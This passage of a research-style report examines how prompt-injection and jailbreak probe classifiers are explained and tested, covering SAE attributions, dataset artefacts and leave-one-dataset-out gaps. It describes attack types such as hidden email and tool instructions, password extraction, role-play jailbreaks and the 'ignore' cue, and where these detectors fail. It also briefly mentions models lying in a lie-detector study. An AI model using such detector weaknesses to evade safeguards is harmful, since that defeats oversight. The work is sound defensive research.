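| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 26.1 | 37.0 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4 | 65.2 | 14.2 |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4 | 58.4 | 13.0 |
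| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 69.1 | 76.6 | 7.5 |
| Dolly | Benign questions and tasks | 99.6 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

Adding up these minimums over the whole benchmark gives about 10,100 prompts out of 105,034, or 9.6 per cent.

An explanation matters most when the main probe has blocked a prompt. About 95 per cent of the BIPIA prompts are attacks, and the two accuracies imply that the SAE probe let through more than half of the attacks that the main probe caught. For one of these prompts, a developer could still list the features with the largest positive shares, and every share would be correct. But the list would give an analyst reasons to block the prompt taken from the SAE probe, which did not block it.

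These figures come from probes that had not seen BIPIA in training. A company would train both probes on every dataset it had, and they might then agree more often. Some of the disagreement may come from the threshold, since BIPIA's best threshold in Fomin's tests was 0.01 rather than 0.5. But attackers invent new kinds of prompt, and the results on unseen datasets are the better guide to those.

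The difference in layers explains little of the gap. A probe that Fomin trained on raw activations from layer 27 classified 59.9 per cent of BIPIA correctly, still far more than the SAE probe at the same layer. The SAE probe did better, however, in a partial test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. It caught every attack in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on raw activations from the same layer caught 28.7 per cent. The two probes therefore disagreed on at least 71.3 per cent of the dataset.

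Fomin also trained more than one version of the SAE probe. The version behind the published accuracies penalises large weights more strongly than the one he used to find unstable features, so a feature's weight may differ between the two. For the role-play prompt that illustrates his explanations, he gives the formula for the SAE probe and a probability of 0.896. He gives no separate score from the main classifier, so readers cannot check whether it would have blocked the prompt as confidently, or at all.

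Even if the SAE probe and the main probe always agreed, an explanation of one might not apply to the other, because two probes can make the same decisions with different weights. A developer can test whether an explanation carries over by removing the phrase that activates the top feature and checking whether the main probe's logit also falls. The simplest solution is to use the SAE probe itself as the classifier. This would raise accuracy on unseen datasets from 68.3 to 76.2 per cent on Gemma-3-27B, but lower it from 81.8 to 74.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. A company whose business is blocking attacks may not accept that loss of accuracy for a better explanation.

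### Splitting the main probe's logit into SAE features

There is a way to explain the main probe directly, provided that it takes its activations from the same layer as the SAE. An SAE has a decoder as well as an encoder. The decoder assigns each feature j a direction dⱼ, which is a vector as long as the activation itself. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation zⱼ, adds the results, and adds a constant vector, b_dec. The total is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error is whatever is missing:

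h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec + error.

Write w, without a subscript, for the main probe's full list of weights, and w·h for the sum of each number in h times its weight. Because the probe is linear, it can be applied to each part of h separately:

w·h + b = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b_dec + w·error + b.

This identity holds for every prompt. Feature j contributes zⱼ(w·dⱼ) to the main probe's logit, so w·dⱼ acts as its weight there. This weight need not resemble wⱼ, the weight the SAE probe learned for the same feature. The SAE probe doesn't receive the error, so training may push its weights up or down to make up for the missing information.

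*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the same projection to find which SAE features a probe is sensitive to. It ranks features by their alignment with the probe's weights and ignores how active they are on any particular prompt. That suits a developer who wants an overview of the probe. The teacher needs the activations included, because a feature that is inactive on her prompt contributes nothing to the sum, however well it aligns. The paper also treats the sum over features as an approximation to the probe's output, so it leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error.

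A small invented example shows what can go missing. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the probe has weights (2, −1) and bias −4.6, and b_dec is zero. A prompt has activation (3, 1). The SAE represents it with a role-play feature with activation 2 and direction (1, 0), and a chemicals feature with activation 1 and direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Part of the activation | Vector | Share of the logit |
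|---|---|---|
| Role-play | (2, 0) | 4.0 |
| Chemicals | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| SAE error | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Bias of the probe | | −4.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 0.4 |

The logit is above zero, so the probe blocks the prompt. Without the error, the logit would be −0.2 and the prompt would pass. An explanation that lists role-play and chemicals gives both contributions correctly, but on this prompt the features alone don't reach the threshold. The error adds the missing 0.6, and because it has no label, nobody can tell what in the prompt tipped the decision.

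The size of the error does not determine its share either, because the share depends on how far the error points in the direction of the probe's weights. An error of (0.4, −0.2) is as long as the one in the table but would add 1.0 to the logit, while an error of (0.2, 0.4), also the same length, would add nothing.

Fomin could not have used this method on his main classifier, because he had no SAE for layer 31 and the layers between 27 and 31 are nonlinear. He could have used layer 27 for the main classifier instead. His probe on raw activations from that layer had a slightly higher average accuracy on unseen datasets than the layer 31 probe (82.3 per cent against 81.8), doing better on LLMail and worse on BIPIA. He chose layer 31 because it is the final layer and earlier probing work had commonly used it. A company that does not need to use layer 31 could use layer 27 and get an exact account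 of its main probe, with the error listed as a separate item.

### What the SAE error may contain

The evidence suggests that the error has a good deal of structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the errors of several hundred SAEs from the original activations. A linear formula predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent between SAEs, and it predicted the size of the error more accurately. A linear probe is also a linear formula on the activations, so it can use the predictable part of the error. The error's share of the logit could then be consistently high for one kind of prompt and consistently low for another, whereas random noise would not favour any kind of prompt.

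A larger SAE would help only partly. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma models, when the number of active features was fixed, the part of the error that a linear formula could not predict stayed about constant as the SAEs grew. They also tested SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, but not the one Fomin used. The size of the error became much less predictable in the last few layers, so the numbers may not carry over to his layer 27.

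The most direct evidence on safety classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. One probe used SAE features, one used raw activations, and one used only the SAE error, the part of an activation that the SAE leaves out. The error probe did about as well as the other two. Where the feature probe did worse than the raw-activation probe, adding the error probe's prediction closed the gap. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, but the results show that the SAE error can hold enough information to classify a prompt.

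Bricken and colleagues suggest that this result may come from shrinkage. Their SAE's training penalised large activations, so the SAE understates every feature, and a little of each one remains in the error. In that case, the error contains only concepts already on the list, and the developer only has to scale the shares up. Alternatively, the error may contain concepts for which the SAE has no feature, and which the list therefore omits. Engels and colleagues concluded that shrinkage did not account for most of the predictable error in their SAEs, but those SAEs had a different design, so the question is still open for Anthropic's.

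Missing concepts are a particular worry in safety work because most SAEs learn from ordinary text, where attacks on language models are rare. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the activations of a small chat model, one with general text, mostly from the web, and one with chat transcripts. They then tested how well each could rebuild the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activation on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the general-text SAE to rebuild the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. A developer would have missed this difference by looking only at the variance in activations each SAE explained on chat data, which was 75 per cent for the general-text SAE and 81 per cent for the chat SAE.

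Training an SAE on the right kind of text may therefore shrink the unexplained share. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones, and that a linear formula could predict less of that error. A safety company could do the same with prompts and attacks, but good reconstruction alone would not show that the SAE had found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3). The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in this simple setting but only 43 per cent in a harder one. An SAE can therefore rebuild most of an activation from directions that do not correspond to the concepts that produced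 it. The shares in the identity above would still add up, but their labels would mean little.

Researchers often call the SAE's error "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that published figures under this name measure different things. Some give the variance that the SAE fails to explain, and others give the error's weight in a larger map of the model's computations. A blocked user instead needs to know w·error on her own prompt, compared with the distance between the prompt's logit and the threshold. A developer can calculate w·error with one extra dot product, and an explanation that omits it may make the named features look more decisive than they were.

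### What the features do inside the language model

Neither probe shows whether the language model itself uses a feature to produce its answer. Fomin notes that his feature contributions measure influence on the classifier's score and are not interventions on the underlying model. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers would have to change it inside the model and observe the output.

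Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with their film-review probes. They used an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and selected 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active on at least 5 per cent of a set of validation sentences. They ablated these features, which sets their activations to zero, and steered them, which adds to their activations in proportion to each feature's usual strength. After each change, they decoded the features back into an activation, let GPT-2 finish its computation, and measured the shift in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared each run with one in which the SAE encoded and decoded the activation with no feature changed, so that the SAE's reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the feature.

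They then tested whether attributions from the probe predicted these effects. One correlation compares the sizes of the attribution and the effect, and the other compares their directions, towards "wonderful" or "awful". The main results for the linear probe come from steering all 116 features at the last token.

| Score given to each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
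|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over sentences | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The correlations of 0.256 and 0.410 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP was therefore modestly informative about the size of a feature's effect on GPT-2 but not about its direction. The plain weights were informative about direction but not size. Results for the nonlinear probe were similar, as SHAP correlated with the size of the effect at 0.279 but did not correlate reliably with its direction.

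SHAP's failure on direction is less damaging than it looks, because it may result from averaging. In a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value averaged over many sentences is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean activation in 100 reference sentences. Both groups are random samples of the same film reviews, so the difference should be mostly chance, and the sign of the average would match the sign of the weight only about half the time. The size of the average would be more reliable, since features with large weights and variable activations tend to have large averages, whether positive or negative.

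A blocked user would get attributions for her own prompt, not an average over thousands. In the closest comparison, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features in 100 individual sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the linear probe's SHAP values for that sentence had a mean correlation of 0.202 with the size of the ablation effects and 0.144 with their direction. Averaged SHAP values had correlations of 0.285 and −0.311. The sentence-level values are clearly better on direction, but both of their correlations are weak. Their correlation with size rises to 0.414 if inactive features are included, mainly because removing an inactive feature does nothing and the sentence's own attributions reflect which features are inactive.

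Nobody knows which features ought to matter in natural sentences, so the researchers also made 100 sentence pairs for each of two kinds of edit. They either deleted the only emotional word from a review or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether attributions ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUC was 0.792 for added words but 0.520 for deleted words, which is barely better than guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs.

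Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The result may also arise partly because a feature tied to the deleted word is often inactive afterwards, which leaves little to attribute. Either way, the result fits the earlier observation that a list of active features reveals little about what a prompt lacks.

This evidence is fragile. When the researchers repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 80 tests for the linear probe or the 70 for the nonlinear one remained significant after correction. The average correlations hardly changed, at 0.264 for SHAP with size and 0.320 for weights with direction, so the more likely explanation is that 20 features are too few to detect a modest effect. But the ten draws came from the same 116 features, so they don't test whether the findings hold anywhere else. The study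 covers one SAE at one layer of GPT-2, a small, old model, and uses two words to measure how the model rates a film. Classifying attacks is a different task, in a model that has had safety training.

The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so the low correlations do not indicate errors in them. The correlations show that a correct description of a probe can be a poor description of the model beneath it. The probe learned which features go along with favourable reviews, while GPT-2's later layers predict the next word and may rely on quite different features.

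### Features that matter only together

The effects of removing features add up in a linear probe, but they may not in a language model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features whose joint effect differs from anything they do alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, they tested three features labelled as philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of these at moderate strength, the model still wrote a sensible recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together, some of its recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and quantities.

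The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs. To test whether suppressing any three features would produce them, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three at the same strength, and the codes appeared in none of 360 outputs. Random changes of matching size produced them in 6 of 2,400. Suppressing the other sets damaged the text in different ways, sometimes badly, so the finding applies only to this kind of damage. It also rests on few cases, four of them from the recipe prompt. In a related experiment on Gemma-2-2B, three features together disrupted 58 per cent of ordinary answers, while one of them alone, at the same strength, disrupted none.

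An analyst who tested these features one at a time would conclude that the model needed none of them for recipes. The same problem arose with cues A, B and C above, where two cues made up for the loss of the strongest. A list with one number per feature cannot show an effect that several features produce together.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that a feature's effects cannot always be predicted from its label. One Gemma feature was most active on text in which the model disclaims having human qualities. Pushing it in the negative direction reduced such disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent of answers, as expected from the label. The text remained fluent, but the model also began to speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6 per cent, which could not have been predicted from the label.

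Fomin cites this work as a related sign that SAE explanations are fragile. It is only indirectly relevant to his own lists, because the experiments steered a model's written output and did not test a classifier. The results would apply to his explanations only if someone read those explanations as accounts of how Llama works.

### Whether a blocked user needs to know about the model

The teacher asked why the system blocked her prompt. The main probe made that decision, so an explanation faithful to the main probe answers her question even if Llama does not use the listed features. In one arrangement that Fomin suggests for closed models, Llama runs alongside the production model only to supply activations to the classifier. The production model answers the user, so what Llama's later layers would have done with a role-play feature does not affect the conversation.

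The teacher's next question, how to reword the prompt, does involve the language model, but a different part of it. Rewording changes the activations the probe reads through the layers below it, while steering experiments change a feature and observe the layers above. Even a perfect account of how role-play affects Llama's answers would not show whether dropping the word "villain" lowers her score. Xie and Al-Moubayed's edited sentences are closer to her situation than their steering tests because the edits start by changing words.

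An explanation needs to be faithful to the language model when it makes a claim about that model. The Zenity Labs post comes close to making such a claim when it describes SAE features as concepts that the model "thinks" about. It also suggests that Llama recognises malicious prompts but has trouble saying so, because a probe on its activations catches more attacks than Llama does when asked directly. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but only interventions on Llama could show whether Llama uses it. A company would need such experiments to tell a user "the AI understood your request as an attack", but not to tell her "our classifier responded to role-play".

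## How dataset artefacts enter a safety classifier

"Our classifier responded to role-play" may be a faithful explanation of why the system blocked the drama teacher, but it does not explain why role-play raised the score. The probe learned its weights from labelled prompts, and training favours whatever separates the malicious prompts from the benign ones in that collection. Some of those differences are dataset artefacts, regularities that predict the label because of how someone built the dataset, not because they make a prompt malicious.

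Every prompt in Mosscap, Fomin's dataset of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the assistant), which gives the password as LIGHTHOUSE. Since all the prompts in Mosscap are attacks, a classifier can learn to treat that system prompt as a sign of malice. This works on every Mosscap prompt but fails when someone asks the same assistant a harmless question. The same can happen with any dataset that is wholly malicious or wholly benign, because anything that identifies the dataset then predicts the label, such as a file format, a language or a common opening line.

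Artefacts can also come from repetition in an attack dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks share a single request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A detector trained on them could learn to recognise the request instead of the attack, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. Fomin relates the problem to earlier work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that models often got the right answers for the wrong reasons.

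### What the source of a prompt gives away

Fomin capped most of his 18 datasets at 10,000 prompts and merged a small one, Gandalf, into Mosscap because both use the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt. Of the 17 that remain, six contain only attacks, five only benign prompts, and six contain both.

The single-class datasets are easy to recognise from their format. Each example in InjecAgent contains a tool call and a machine-readable description of the tools, a format that none of the five benign datasets shares. The emails in LLMail all carry attacks and are laid out with the words "Subject" and "Body", while the Enron dataset contains real business emails, all benign. A classifier can therefore use an email's layout to predict its label.

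A prompt's source dataset alone is enough to classify it with high accuracy. Consider a lookup table that ignores the text of each prompt and gives it a score equal to the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. On Fomin's figures, this table would have an AUC of about 0.97 and would label about 90 per cent of the prompts correctly at a threshold of 0.5. It would be useless on a working service, where prompts arrive without a dataset name.

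### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The usual way to test a classifier is cross-validation. Fomin's version shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five equal parts. A probe trains on four parts and labels the fifth, and the process repeats until every part has been labelled. The training data never includes the prompt being tested, but it does include thousands of others from the same dataset. The probe can therefore use the same information as the lookup table if it can recognise a prompt's source from the text.

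Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation prevents this by training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. With 17 datasets, this takes 17 probes. Fomin borrowed the procedure from research on domain generalisation, which studies how well models perform on data from new sources.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. AUC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Cross-validation AUC was above 0.99 on all four models, so a developer who relied on it would not have known that the probes on the two Qwen models were much worse than the others on new data.

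The gap also varies between datasets. Six have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy on prompts from familiar and unfamiliar sources. The table also gives the accuracy of the lookup table, which uses only the dataset's name.

| Dataset | Lookup table (%) | Probe, dataset included in training (%) | Probe, dataset left out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
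| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 60 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 100 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 63 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 70 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two probe columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The drop on Jayavibhav is far too large to dismiss as a sampling difference, and it is also the hardest to explain by single-class datasets. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help a probe label them. A probe that gets 94.5 per cent right must have found something that separates the two halves, and much of it evidently does not apply to other datasets. For instance, the halves may come from different sources and differ in style.

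Inconsistent labels across datasets may be another reason. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a review by a security company, lists Jayavibhav under "Use With Caution" and explains that "benign" there means free of prompt injections. A plain request for something dangerous could therefore count as benign, whereas another of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench, consists entirely of such requests and labels them malicious. A probe that applied AdvBench's definition to such a request in Jayavibhav would be scored as wrong.

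SafeGuard is also mixed, but the probe does almost as well on it when it is left out of training. Its attacks may resemble attacks in general, or they may only resemble those in another of the 17 datasets. Fomin warns that LODO understates the problem when datasets share a method of construction.

An overall average hides these differences. Fomin points out that benign datasets such as Dolly, on which the probe is nearly perfect either way, pull the average gap down. The weighted gap is 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is almost all attacks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar effect in widely used tests of distribution shift. Models that do better on familiar data usually seem to do better on unfamiliar data too. But on some subsets, sometimes more than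 half of the unfamiliar data, those models did worse.

Two features of Fomin's test affect the size of the gap, in opposite directions. The LODO figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 different probes, and the same score need not mean the same thing from one probe to another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so part of the gap may come from mismatched scales rather than artefacts. But an audit found that 10.5 per cent of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one dataset is left out, copies of its duplicated prompts remain in training, which inflates the LODO result. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap or leave it unchanged.

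### Whether dataset identity overlaps with the safety signal

A probe can exploit the source of a prompt only if the activations contain information about that source. To test whether they do, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was 96.6 per cent accurate using SAE features, compared with 5.6 per cent for random guessing among 18 datasets. A similar classifier was 89.1 per cent accurate using the raw activations that the main probe uses.

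This result is unsurprising, because emails, tool calls and trivia questions are different kinds of text, which a good language model should represent differently. It shows that the information is available, but not that the safety classifier uses it.

Fomin therefore looked for overlap between the two classifiers. He took the weights of a classifier that tells the 17 datasets apart from raw activations, and extracted from them 16 perpendicular directions in activation space, q₁ to q₁₆, each of length 1. (Sixteen directions are enough to describe the differences between 17 sets of weights.) If w is the safety probe's weight vector, the share of it that lies in these directions is

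((w·q₁)² + … + (w·q₁₆)²) / (w·w).

For a weight vector unrelated to the datasets, this share should average 16/4,096, or about 0.4 per cent. Fomin found 9.2 per cent.

He then removed the directions from every activation h, replacing it with

h − (h·q₁)q₁ − … − (h·q₁₆)q₁₆,

and repeated the LODO test. If the directions carried nothing but artefacts, the probe should have become better at handling unfamiliar datasets. Instead, its accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss was not simply the result of having fewer numbers to work with.

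Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets than it did overall. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Accuracy on LLMail may have risen because the probe could no longer associate the look of an email with the benign Enron messages. Accuracy on InjecAgent may have fallen because the same operation removed something that attacks hidden in documents have in common. If the overall figure weights datasets by size, LLMail's gain alone raised it by about two points, and accuracy on all the other prompts, taken together, fell by about four.

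Fomin concludes that the directions which identify datasets partly overlap with those which indicate malice, but does not claim that one causes the other. Because so many of the benchmark's datasets contain only one class, some overlap would appear even if the probe had learned only malice. A direction that represented harmful intent would help to tell AdvBench from Dolly, so the dataset classifier would use it too. The 9.2 per cent may therefore mean that the safety probe relies on artefacts, that the dataset classifier relies on malice, or both. The fall in accuracy shows that at least some of what Fomin removed was useful for detecting attacks in unfamiliar datasets.

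This makes the problem hard to fix once the data are collected. Fomin also tried training against a dataset classifier, reweighting the prompts by dataset size or attack category, balancing the classes and, on Gemma, deleting features that depended on particular datasets. None of these raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

A later study, David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), had somewhat more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe used the activation at the end of it. When each of nine datasets containing attacks was left out of training in turn, this raised the AUC on Llama by an average of 3.8 points. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it by 3.6 points, so the improvement evidently did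 not depend on telling the model what to look for. David and Fomin do not claim to have eliminated the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, or to have shown that the probe now detects harmfulness itself.

### Artefacts or new kinds of attack

The gap may also reflect an ordinary limit on what a classifier can learn from examples, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. For example, when Fomin leaves out Mosscap, the probe loses its main source of password extraction attempts and may miss them because they are new to it. Kramár and colleagues, who built the probes for Gemini, concluded that changes in the kind of input remain a difficult problem for both probes and classifiers based on language models.

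Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, such as all the jailbreak datasets at once, so that the probe had no related examples to learn from. The pooled AUC fell by a further 2.8 points, compared with the 8.4-point drop from cross-validation to leaving out one dataset at a time (LODO). If the novelty of the attacks were the main problem, the further drop should have been much larger.

The effect depended heavily on the category. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent, so training on either of the two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, had improved accuracy on the other, and the innocent explanation fits well here. But leaving related datasets out of training made almost no difference to accuracy on jailbreaks, which fell from 70.8 to 69.8 per cent, or on indirect injections, which fell from 62.3 to 61.6. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other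 two datasets of indirect injections were also left out.

These results suggest that the probe can fail even when its training data includes attacks from the same category. However, they don't show how much of the 8.4 points comes from artefacts and how much from novelty, because the categories are so broad. The jailbreak category, for example, contains one dataset of role-play and similar tricks and another of multilingual prompts. The second could be entirely new to a probe trained on the first, even though both have the same category label.

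A better test would keep the attack the same and change its surroundings. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) came close to this in a study of fifteen released prompt-injection detectors. The training data for one detector, PIGuard, included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu hid all 62 in product names in a simulated shop's database, where an automated assistant would encounter them. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the injections that used attacks from its training data and 55.8 per cent of the others. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were absent from the training data, but training on an attack gave no visible advantage in the new setting.

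Detection rates varied greatly with how closely the training data resembled the test setting. PIGuard's training data also included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. With its threshold set by Liu to allow 1 per cent false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of BIPIA's injections. Under the same rule, it caught 2.1 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use software tools. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on inputs that resemble tool output, caught 82.2 per cent on AgentDojo, although its training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks.

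Unfamiliar settings also caused false alarms. In one AgentDojo task, a tool confirms a password change with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gave this harmless output a score of 1.00, the highest possible. These detectors classify text rather than activations, so the figures do not apply to Fomin's probe. They do, however, make it unlikely that new kinds of attack explain the whole gap.

### Superficial cues in other safety classifiers

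Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the cues directly in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but most of them missed the majority of attacks from other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, for example, caught 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This test is harsher than Fomin's because a probe that has seen only two datasets can use any difference between them to separate them.

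The researchers then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with AdvBench as its malicious dataset, still flagged 79.4 per cent of the rewritten prompts. When the language model also paraphrased the harmless versions, the probe flagged only 4.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased rather than what they ask for. The first result strongly supports this, because requests about bread are harmless. The second is more ambiguous, because the same kind of probe classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, whether or not they were harmful. It may have classified the paraphrases as benign only because they no longer resembled AdvBench. Testing paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would help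 to separate the two explanations.

Llama-3.1-8B could recognise the requests that its probes missed. When prompted directly, it classified 99.5 per cent of HarmBench correctly. The probes' weakness therefore came from what they had learned from two datasets.

Single words can also act as cues. The same probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *InjecGuard* (2024) reported that guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, had similarly learned to associate words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore", with the malicious label. The drama teacher's prompt could trigger a false alarm in both ways, since it has the form of a role-play jailbreak and mentions two dangerous chemicals.

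Some newer guard models rarely flag harmless prompts that contain a single trigger word. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing trigger words that *InjecGuard* introduced to test for this problem. Granite, the worst affected, flagged 1.77 per cent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none with one or two trigger words and 2.65 per cent with three, and ShieldGemma flagged none at all.

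Artefacts can also make a classifier too lenient. Some guard models check a language model's answers instead of the user's prompts, and developers often use safety-trained models to generate the training examples. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) explains that refusals in these examples are nearly always labelled "harmless", so a guard model can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence that an answer is safe. The researchers tested nine guard models from six families and found that this shortcut grew stronger as the wording expressed a refusal more completely. A harmful answer that contains such wording could therefore receive too low a harm score.

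The most direct remedy is to collect examples that break the correlation between the artefact and the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect when a language model is lying. In one of its datasets, the model gave every false answer while playing a character and every true answer as its normal self, so the system prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. Most of the probes separated true from false answers reasonably well on this dataset, but some of those failed when true and false answers were given under the same character's system prompt, which removed the clue. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be to add harmless questions under the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt, or ordinary tool calls in the format of InjecAgent.

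## Whether attributions reveal the artefacts a classifier uses

A developer must identify an artefact before collecting examples that break it. Feature attributions should help, because if a classifier relies on the layout of emails, a layout feature should rank near the top. Two different problems are called distortion, and they should be separated before testing whether this happens.

If the classifier blocked the drama teacher because of an artefact involving role-play, an explanation that lists role-play is accurate, and only the classifier is distorted. If the explanation lists toxic language instead, or omits role-play, it is distorted too. An explanation can also list role-play when the classifier ignores it, and the developer will then collect new role-play examples needlessly. Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing, independently of the explanation, what the classifier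 relies on.

### Planting an artefact

Researchers can test whether attributions reveal an artefact by planting one. They add a false cue to the training data, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it first.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with classifiers of film reviews and toxic comments. They enlarged each training set by 20 per cent with copies of some of its texts, inserting made-up words at random positions and labelling the copies by those words alone. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two words appearing together or in a particular order. The researchers then tested the classifiers on texts in which only the inserted words predicted the label. Classifiers trained with these words were at least 99.7 per cent accurate,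 while those trained without them were 50 per cent accurate, which is chance.

The table shows how many of the cue words in short film reviews each attribution method ranked highest. BERT is an early transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the LSTM is an older design.

| Method | BERT, one word (%) | BERT, ordered pair (%) | LSTM, one word (%) | LSTM, ordered pair (%) |
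|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99 | 100 | 95 | 51 |
| Gradient-times-input | 29 | 31 | 100 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29 | 31 | 100 | 83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 71 | 71 | 100 | 71 |
| LIME | 98 | 77 | 100 | 85 |

Gradient-times-input did well on the LSTM but missed most of the cues on BERT, so a developer who had checked it only on the LSTM would have been wrong to trust it on BERT. The size of the gradient worked best on BERT, but it has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score. The figures come from a single trained copy of each model, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

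On a linear probe, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and SHAP give the same attributions when all use a baseline of zero. The size of the gradient gives only the size of each feature's weight. The choice of method matters more when someone traces the probe's logit back through the language model to the words of the prompt. Attributions to words would be more useful to the teacher than a list of features.

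A classifier may ignore a planted cue if the real content predicts the label well enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled this out by assigning the labels at random before planting the cue. Any classifier that clearly beats chance on new examples must then be using the cue. In one experiment they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifiers were more than 97 per cent accurate, so they must have been using the articles. Some researchers treat attention weights as attributions, but on average over 11 training runs, the articles received only 10.3 per cent of the total attention weight. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words, so this was hardly more than they would have received if the weight had been spread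 evenly.

Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, the models sometimes selected those too. A developer would have wrongly concluded that the unrelated articles influenced the decision.

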